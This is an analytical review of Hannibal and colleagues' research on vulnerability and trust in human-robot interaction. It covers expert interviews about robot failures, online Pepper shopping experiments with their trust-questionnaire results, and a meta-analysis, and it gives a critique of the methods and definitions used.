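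The words "if and only if" make accepting vulnerability both sufficient and necessary for trust, and both claims have problems. Suppose a woman lends her brother money that she needs back. She is almost certain he will gamble it away and has given up hoping otherwise, but she can't bring herself to refuse him. She knowingly accepts vulnerability, yet she doesn't trust him to repay her. Mayer and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition also requires the person who trusts to expect that the other party will do what matters.

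The philosopher Karen Jones describes a mother who trusts her teenage daughter to look after the house without already believing that the daughter will behave well, because being trusted may encourage her to. This is a reason to leave expectation out of the definition of trust, since requiring a firm expectation would exclude the mother. Hannibal's definition includes her, but it also includes the sister. Requiring at least some hope that B will do C would separate the two cases.

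The phrase "voluntarily agrees" fits Abramović, who chose to perform, better than it fits the customer, who never thought about the marketing department. Hannibal follows the sociologist Guido Möllering in holding that people take trust for granted until something goes wrong, and it is hard to agree to a danger that one hasn't noticed. Small children also trust their parents without agreeing to anything. Hannibal restricts her study to people who are free to choose whether to trust, which excludes small children but not the customer. The definition works best for deliberate trust, unless "agrees" can cover acceptance that people never think about.

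### Flaws, needs and blunders

The word "vulnerability" has several meanings. In computer security, it means a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and engineers have developed a scoring system for such flaws in robots. Disaster researchers use it for a community's exposure to floods or earthquakes. A robot can be vulnerable to outside hazards in this way, as a power station can. But the harm often falls on someone other than the robot. Wolfert and colleagues (2020) found that someone who controls a social robot can use it to pressure people into letting it into guarded areas or giving away personal information.

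Philosophers and legal theorists often use "vulnerability" to mean something that belongs to being human. The legal theorist Martha Fineman argued in 2008 that everyone is vulnerable because everyone depends on other people and on institutions, and that the word should not be reserved for groups such as the poor or the elderly. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for human-like AI, builds on Fineman's view and distinguishes three kinds of human vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes with having a body, feelings and a need for care. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as bereavement or poverty. Vulnerability is "pathogenic" when an attempt to help creates or worsens it, as might happen if a widower's children visited less often because he had a companion robot.

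Bereavement and poverty hurt people because people already have needs and attachments. A robot at the top of a staircase may have nothing comparable that a fall could threaten, so it may not be situationally vulnerable. The obligations also differ. According to *Situating Vulnerability*, people have duties because others can suffer harm at their hands. A manufacturer also has a duty to repair a robot's security flaw, but it owes that duty to the robot's users.

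HRI researchers have also used the word "vulnerability" for a robot's mistakes, and most often for scripted remarks in which it admits a weakness. Coeckelbergh suggested in 2010 that people feel empathy partly because they recognize their own vulnerability in each other, and that a robot companion would have to act as a "vulnerability mirror" too. Hannibal accepts this idea, provided the robot need not have the same vulnerabilities as a person. A robot that says it gets lonely is imitating a human weakness, while a failing battery is a weakness of its own. She wanted to know what other vulnerabilities of their own robots have.

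### Interviews with eight roboticists

Between December 2019 and June 2020, Hannibal interviewed eight experts from Europe and North America for about half an hour each. Each needed a background in robotics, experience in HRI or social robotics, or a research interest in trust. Hannibal and Weiss explain that researchers can study robots' vulnerabilities only from the outside, because robots have no experiences to report. Hannibal asked when a robot could be said to be vulnerable, which vulnerabilities mattered most, who would suffer if nobody dealt with them, and how to reduce them. She left "vulnerable" undefined to see whether the experts could make sense of the word.

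She labelled passages in the transcripts with the experts' own phrases and sorted them into 13 categories, guided partly by earlier lists of robot failures and security flaws. She then grouped the categories under four themes, which she called embodiment, processing, people and setting.

Marc Hanheide of the University of Lincoln recalled an accident that involved nearly all of them. A museum robot drove straight into a hole that construction workers had made in the floor to reach some wiring. Its sensors did not detect the danger, which is a problem of embodiment. It also could not interpret the signs people put up to protect each other, which is a problem of processing. Hanheide pointed out that people who put striped tape around building work consider only how humans see it. The setting also contributed, because the floor did not normally have a hole in it.

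Under embodiment, the experts also mentioned loose cables, fragile sensors and hacking. Michael Zillich, whose company makes a soft skin for robots, described a deliberate weakness that makes the robot stop moving if something punctures the skin. Under processing, the experts mentioned robots that learn bad behaviour from people or make decisions with incomplete information. Under setting, Birgit Graf had seen robots fail to get through the narrow corridors of care homes and hospitals. A friend of Hanheide's had more or less unconsciously rearranged her home around the places where her robot got stuck.

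The examples about people involved exploiting or mistreating robots. Paul Robinette had studied teams of humans and robots playing Capture the Flag on open water, where some players steered into slightly unsafe positions because they knew the robot would turn away to avoid them. Hanheide had watched workers try to sabotage robots to avoid being outperformed, and several experts described people kicking, pushing or hitting robots.

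Wagner, one of the eight, had earlier replaced vulnerability with risk. He said the topic was not well suited to robots because it suggested that they had a will or intentions. Graf found vulnerability "so human" an attribute that she preferred to speak of situations in which a robot could run into problems. Kristin Schaefer-Lay, who worked for the US Army's research laboratory, was more comfortable with the term. She thought robot vulnerabilities were almost always undesirable in the military but might help build trust in healthcare.

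Graf's wording seems to fit all 13 categories. A robot has run into problems if its tyre is worn, if it has learned something foolish or if a jealous colleague has unplugged it. The interviews are a useful catalogue of what goes wrong when robots work among people. They are weaker evidence that these problems are vulnerabilities, because Hannibal introduced that word in her questions and two of the experts resisted it.

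Hannibal was surprised that malicious people were one of the main dangers to robots. People were the second most frequent theme in what eight experts said, with 59 coded passages in her dissertation and 57 in the chapter with Weiss. These counts measure how much the experts talked about the subject, not how often people attack robots. A robot can't rely on people who abuse it to respect its weaknesses. Hannibal concluded that if people and robots need some mutual trust to work together, researchers should ask whether robots can trust people as well as whether people can trust robots.

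Hannibal recognizes that this mutual trust would be unusual. Accounts of mutual trust usually assume two parties with equal power and moral standing, while a robot is at most something that people can treat well or badly, and it has no choice about taking part. For now she favours practical remedies that Tolmeijer and colleagues proposed in 2020, such as having the robot apologize, show emotion or bring in an authority figure. She leaves open whether HRI researchers would gain from treating abuse as a problem of trust. A delivery robot would benefit from estimating which passers-by are likely to kick it, but if it calculates the chance of a kick and drives on, it is taking a risk in Wagner's sense, and it is hard to see what describing it as vulnerable would add.

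### What a robot has at stake

Hannibal and Weiss quote a passage from Coeckelbergh that a sceptic could also quote. He writes that people are not vulnerable "in the way a building or a bridge is vulnerable", because they put themselves at risk by working, loving and hoping. Hannibal and Weiss extend the idea to robots, arguing that human behaviour affects them too, although perhaps without "the same existential consequences". But human behaviour also affects bridges, for example when someone drives an overloaded lorry across one. Unlike a bridge, the museum robot moved itself into danger when it drove into the hole, but it was not hoping for anything when it did so.

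Elder (2020), in *How could you even ask that?*, gives a reason to think the difference matters. On the question of whether robots deserve moral consideration, Elder criticizes both philosophers who look only at a robot's inner states and those who look only at its effects on people. Elder argues that in a real relationship, each party takes in how the other sees things and what the other cares about, which is hard to do with something that has no outlook and cares about nothing. People in relationships also care whether someone's appearance matches what is going on inside. If a robot says it dreads being switched off but feels no dread, the person who comforts it has misunderstood the situation.

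Wagner's substitution of "risk" for "vulnerability" creates a dilemma for Hannibal. If being vulnerable just means facing risk and uncertainty, robots are vulnerable, but the word adds nothing and Wagner was right to replace it. If it also means that the harm would matter to the one who suffers it, the word describes something about human trust that "risk" leaves out, but then robots, as far as anyone knows, are not vulnerable.

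Hannibal and Weiss would reply that robots have vulnerabilities of their own kind, which only partly overlap with human ones and arise in particular situations. The museum accident partly supports them, since the striped tape would not have been on a list of the robot's defects. Engineers clearly should study the whole situation. But worn tyres and an icy road also create a danger that neither would create alone, and nobody concludes that the car is vulnerable in the way its driver is.

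The one-sidedness may itself deserve attention. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant use the term "vulnerability gap" for an imbalance in people's dealings with AI systems, and Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, a description of a doctoral project on responsibility, takes its title from them. Calling both the customer and the shop robot vulnerable risks hiding such an imbalance.

Daus shows what it would take to close the gap. The crew of a small boat in a storm can trust each other because anyone who endangers the boat endangers themselves. A robot on board would go down too, but that gives the crew no reason to trust it unless it acts to keep itself afloat. An engineer could program it to do so, and the crew could then count on it to protect itself. But programming it to protect the crew directly would give them much the same assurance, so the shared danger would add little.

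Daus accepts that robots can win people's trust merely by expressing vulnerability, and thinks they need more than this only for "relational autonomy", the freedom that people allow each other once they trust. For example, a researcher can forgive a co-author for missing a draft deadline, knowing that the co-author would also suffer if the project failed. For a robot to allow a person that freedom, it would have to perceive what the person stands to lose and adjust its behaviour to that. Daus judged this unrealistic in 2021 and suggested that people who are given companion robots should also have a social worker. Robots with current language models can pick up a good deal about someone's worries from conversation, so perception is less of an obstacle now, but the robot would still need something of its own to lose if the project failed.

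People say that a seedling is vulnerable to frost without supposing that it feels the cold. They mean that frost is bad for the seedling, not just for the gardener. If a plant can have something at stake without a point of view, sceptics also have to explain why a robot that looks after its own battery and joints can't. They might answer that the robot's goals are really its maker's, but they would need to defend that answer, since a plant bred for its fruit also serves other people's purposes.

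Hannibal and Weiss would have to find a case in which a robot's vulnerability explains something about trust that its liability to fail does not. With Zillich's soft skin, the robot's weakness is a reason to trust it, but an emergency stop button would provide the same reason. They could also give up the claim about mutual trust and lose little, since Hannibal's definition never requires B to be vulnerable. Robots' faults would then matter to trust because those faults expose people to harm. Hannibal has not given up that claim, but she leaves to future work whether "vulnerability" is a useful word for the shortcomings of robots.

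## What studies of vulnerability and trust have found

Besides interviewing roboticists, Hannibal ran two online studies with colleagues on whether people feel vulnerable when a robot helps them shop for clothes, and how that feeling relates to their trust in the robot. They chose an ordinary errand because even small uncertainties can make people feel vulnerable. HRI researchers have mostly studied trust through games with a competitive element, and many think that only a high-risk situation can test it properly.

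### Three mishaps in a clothes shop

Hannibal, Weiss and Charisi (2021), in *The robot may not notice my discomfort*, reported the first study. They had planned to run it in person, but the pandemic forced them to move it online. In May and June 2020, participants clicked through a shopping trip with photographs of Pepper, a commercially available humanoid robot. Pepper greeted them, helped them pick an item of clothing and then let them down in one of three ways, which the survey software chose at random:

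- **Economy:** Pepper offered a discount and then left it out of the final price.
- **Privacy:** Pepper suggested changing the gender on the customer's account because of the clothes they had picked. It then asked whether it could use their answer as training material.
- **Transparency:** Pepper asked for irrelevant information, supposedly to improve its recommendations.

In every version, Pepper then tried to repair the damage and failed. Participants next filled in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire that Ullman and Malle published in 2018. It asks people to rate a robot from 0 to 7 on words such as "skilled" and "competent". The words are grouped into four subscales of four words each, and the subscales are called reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two combine into a score for "Capacity Trust", which is close to reliance, and the last two into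 a score for "Moral Trust", which is closer to the trust people place in one another. Participants can also answer that a word does not fit the robot.

Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had felt vulnerable at any time and whether Pepper had failed to act in their interest, and invited them to explain in their own words. The researchers asked nothing about trust beforehand, because asking might have made people doubt what they normally take for granted.

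They obtained 98 usable responses, from people aged 18 to 75. The average ratings were low:

| MDMT subscale | Economy | Privacy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2.33 | 3.44 | 2.73 |
| Capable | 2.18 | 3.13 | 2.26 |
| Sincere | 2.61 | 3.78 | 3.21 |
| Ethical | 2.10 | 3.92 | 3.20 |

Only the economy and privacy scenarios differed significantly from each other, in the scores for "reliable", "ethical" and Moral Trust overall. People rated a robot that forgot their discount lower than one that queried their gender. Hannibal and colleagues suggest that the risk of losing money is easier to recognize than the risk to privacy.

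Uneven dropout may have biased this comparison, which should otherwise be the study's soundest result because participants were randomly assigned to scenarios. The researchers discarded 364 incomplete surveys. About 30% of participants in the economy scenario finished, compared with 19% in the privacy scenario and 17% in the transparency scenario. If the people Pepper annoyed most were the ones who left, the privacy ratings are higher than they should be. The comparison is reliable only if most of those who left did so before Pepper had done anything wrong.

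Participants who said they had not felt vulnerable rated Pepper as significantly more reliable (3.06 on average) and more ethical (3.42) than those who said they had. The difference in ethical ratings was only just significant (p = 0.047), and differences on the other scales were not. Age may explain part of the difference, because younger participants rated Pepper as more ethical and were less likely to say they had felt vulnerable. The researchers considered these correlations too weak to justify an analysis separating the effects of age and vulnerability.

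In their written answers, many people complained that Pepper gave them too few options, and one wrote that it "made ME the machine in this interaction". Others suspected the shop's motives: "It's obviously acting for the store, not me". The paper's title comes from a comment by someone who found vulnerability very uncomfortable but thought it might be less so with a robot, which, unlike a friend, might not notice the discomfort.

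Some of these complaints are about the survey itself. A customer in a real shop can ignore a robot that offers two unwanted pairs of trousers, but participants had to click on one to continue. It is hard to tell how much of the feeling came from dealing with a robot and how much from filling in a rigid form.

### The privacy scenario on video

In *Tolerating Untrustworthy Robots*, Hannibal, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2022) repeated the privacy scenario with videos of Pepper instead of photographs. They programmed the robot's speech and gestures, filmed it in front of a green screen and added the inside of a clothes shop as the background. Between March and July 2021, they collected 32 usable surveys and discarded 130 incomplete ones. About a week after the survey, they interviewed 11 participants for 25 to 40 minutes each.

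Some people in the first study had struggled to connect the word "vulnerable" with anything that had happened to them. The researchers therefore added an explanation to the question, "feeling uncomfortable or experienced any negative emotions". With that wording, 17 of the 32 said they had felt vulnerable, compared with 8 of the 30 who saw the earlier privacy scenario. The two groups in the new study gave very different ratings:

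| MDMT scale | Felt vulnerable | Did not feel vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2.58 | 4.46 |
| Capable | 1.87 | 3.54 |
| Sincere | 2.36 | 3.72 |
| Ethical | 2.72 | 5.21 |
| Capacity Trust | 2.34 | 4.13 |
| Moral Trust | 2.27 | 4.88 |

All the differences were significant except the one for "sincere". They were large, but the Moral Trust scores come from just seven people who felt vulnerable and five who did not.

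The new wording also makes the result less surprising. Anyone who has just felt annoyed, stupid or powerless because of a robot is likely to rate it poorly, and the same would be true of other machines. The researchers also corrected the question about the robot's motives, because a negation in the original might have confused people. In the first study, people who thought Pepper had acted against their interest had rated it lower on every scale. In the second, 23 of the 32 thought so, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. The sample may have been too small to show a difference, or the original wording of the question may have contributed to the earlier result.

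Hannibal and her colleagues used the interviews to explore Coeckelbergh's distinction between the vulnerability people experience in the moment and the kind they imagine when they think about what might happen. They expected people to raise different worries after a week's reflection, but people gave much the same ones as in the survey.

Pepper's suggestion about gender upset people most clearly. A non-binary participant felt "uncomfortable and sad" when Pepper said the chosen item did not match their gender. An interviewee said clothes are personal and that the robot had intruded on an intimate sphere. These reactions are a better example of vulnerability than irritation with the menu, because Pepper touched on something that mattered to these people and could hurt them.

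### The privacy paradox

Researchers on online shopping use the term "privacy paradox" for cases where people say they care about privacy but hand over personal information for a small reward or fail to take free and simple precautions. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux looked for the same paradox with robots. In a survey, they found that people's privacy concerns had no effect on whether they intended to use a robot. They did not find the paradox in another study that described concrete situations, perhaps because people react differently when the threat to their privacy is specific.

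Hannibal and colleagues believe their results support the paradox. Of the 17 people who had felt vulnerable, 7 would deal with the robot again in the same situation, as would 7 of the 23 who thought it had acted against their interest. Some thought the robot might be useful or would improve, and others were curious or wanted to play with it. One would accept the risk because any technology or human being might act against their interest. These reasons had little to do with privacy. In the interviews, several people added that not much can go wrong in buying clothes.

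The researchers conclude that people may tolerate an untrustworthy robot if it is useful or entertaining. They therefore question the common assumption that designers can make robots more successful by making them more respectful of privacy. They think trustworthiness may matter less than others in the field assume, at least for clothes shopping.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. Most of the people who felt vulnerable did not say they would go back. Those who did were predicting their behaviour in a fictional shop, whereas the privacy paradox concerns what people actually do. The "breach" was also very mild, since Pepper asked for permission before reusing the information. It is consistent for a customer to resent an intrusive question, refuse to answer it and still want help finding a jacket.

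A simpler explanation is that these people were willing to use the robot without trusting it. One interviewee said for a machine "the criteria is not so much trust, but maybe reliability". Another would listen to the robot's suggestions but not count on them when buying anything. Several thought the engineers or the company were responsible. These views are close to those of philosophers who hold that people should merely rely on robots, not trust them, and the participants reached them without prompting from philosophers.

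### Feeling vulnerable and being vulnerable

In both studies, people who felt no vulnerability gave the robot higher ratings than people who did. This is not evidence against Hannibal's thesis that vulnerability is a precondition of trust, because her thesis concerns being open to harm, which people often fail to notice. If the customer who lost the job had filled in the questionnaire as she left the shop, she would probably have said that she did not feel vulnerable and rated the robot highly, because the email arrived only the next day.

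For the same reason, the results cannot support the thesis. A correlation between felt vulnerability and trust ratings does not test whether vulnerability is a precondition of trust, since everyone in the sample may have met the precondition. Similarly, comparing how fast people swim at different depths would not test whether swimming requires water. Hannibal's account also has people being vulnerable before they trust, but her participants reported how they felt after the robot had let them down. A person who took the mishap badly would report more discomfort and give lower trust ratings, even if neither caused the other.

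Hannibal and her colleagues reasoned that if vulnerability is a precondition for trust, it should influence ratings whatever the scenario, while people who don't feel vulnerable should respond more to the details of the situation. When they combined the two studies and kept only participants who had not felt vulnerable, ratings differed between scenarios on more of the scales than in the whole sample. But the two studies had worded the question about vulnerability differently, so "not vulnerable" did not mean the same thing in both. The researchers say the pattern does not confirm their assumption, because it could have many other explanations.

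The researchers are equally open about other weaknesses. Neither study had a control group that saw Pepper without any mishaps, so it is unclear whether the mishaps lowered trust or people would have rated Pepper poorly anyway. The second study had a small sample, and its participants saw the robot only in photographs or videos. It found no significant difference between the two formats, but groups of about 30 could easily miss one. HRI researchers still debate whether a robot on a screen can substitute for one in the room. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) examined this question across 34 studies.

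Hannibal and her colleagues planned to repeat the experiment in a real clothes shop, with and without the privacy breach. This would show whether the breach lowers trust, but not whether vulnerability is a precondition for trust, because customers would be vulnerable in both versions. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary what people stand to lose, for example by guaranteeing half of them that the shop deletes everything they say, and then see whether trust still affects what they confide.

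When participants said that a word did not fit the robot, the researchers treated the answer as missing. Across the two studies, 52 of the 130 participants have no score for ethical, compared with 21 for capable. Presumably most of the 52 thought that at least one of the moral words did not apply to Pepper. The averages for Moral Trust therefore leave out many of the people who doubted that a robot could be moral or immoral. Hannibal's event approach was meant to let researchers study trust without settling what robots are, but many participants seem to have raised that question themselves.

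### Evidence from other experiments

The largest attempt to compare results on vulnerability is the meta-analysis by McKenna and colleagues. They selected 21 studies from 2011 to mid-2020 out of more than 5,000 records, which yielded 36 effect sizes. Each effect size is the difference in trust between two conditions, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The average was 0.36, or 0.33 without four extreme values, so the changes experimenters made to robots or their setting tended to raise trust moderately.

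McKenna and colleagues sorted the studies by how participants were made vulnerable. The average effect was 0.49 when people depended on a robot of unknown competence, 0.26 both when a robot asked for personal information and when people played games with money at stake, and 0.13 when people worked close to a large, heavy robot. Only the first differed significantly from zero, and they advise designers to concentrate on performance.

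That advice goes further than the figures support. The four averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.53), so there is no good evidence that the kind of vulnerability made a difference. The averages also measure the effect of whatever the experimenters changed, such as a robot's voice or gaze, rather than of being vulnerable, and nobody asked the participants how exposed they felt. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that their categories were partly a matter of judgement, and say that researchers who did not know the purpose of the analysis should have done the sorting.

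Two of the 21 studies did vary vulnerability directly, though it was the robot's. Sebo and colleagues (2018) had a robot make either vulnerable or neutral comments during a railway game, and the vulnerable comments raised trust by 0.81 standard deviations among 105 people. Martelaro and colleagues (2016) found an effect of 0.64 among 30 people who built electronic circuits with a robot. These experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than Hannibal's surveys because the researchers controlled what the robot said. They suggest that people trust a robot more when it admits weakness, as Coeckelbergh's idea of a "vulnerability mirror" would predict.

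Studies in the field are hard to compare because researchers mean different things by trust. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles and found that ten gave no definition of trust and another ten used their own. Only eight used Lee and See's definition or that of Mayer and colleagues, two well-known definitions that mention vulnerability. Nine measured trust with questions written for the study, and seven used a validated scale. Razin and Feigh (2024), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, also complain that researchers who study trust in machines disagree about terms and keep inventing new constructs.

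By these standards Hannibal's studies are careful, since she defines trust and uses an established questionnaire, the MDMT. But her definition is about accepting vulnerability, while the MDMT measures what people think of the robot, so the two don't quite match. A person can think a robot is reliable without depending on it for anything. If no human assistant is free, they can also end up depending on a robot they think poorly of.

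Hannibal later studied trust violations in software. *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI*, a 2025 paper she co-authored, describes an online experiment with a mock algorithm called JobMatcher. Participants saw a job match that contained a violation of trust, and different groups received different explanations of it. The explanations had little effect on how far people trusted the algorithm or understood the match. People may want to know a system's reasoning, as the shoppers of 2020 said they did with Pepper, and still not trust it more once they have an explanation. The result also raises doubts about Hannibal and Lindner's hope that robots can become transparent by answering questions. The paper also discusses how trust is harder to measure when people see a lot of agency in an AI system, or very little. For example, someone who regards JobMatcher as a sorting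 program may not know how to rate its sincerity.
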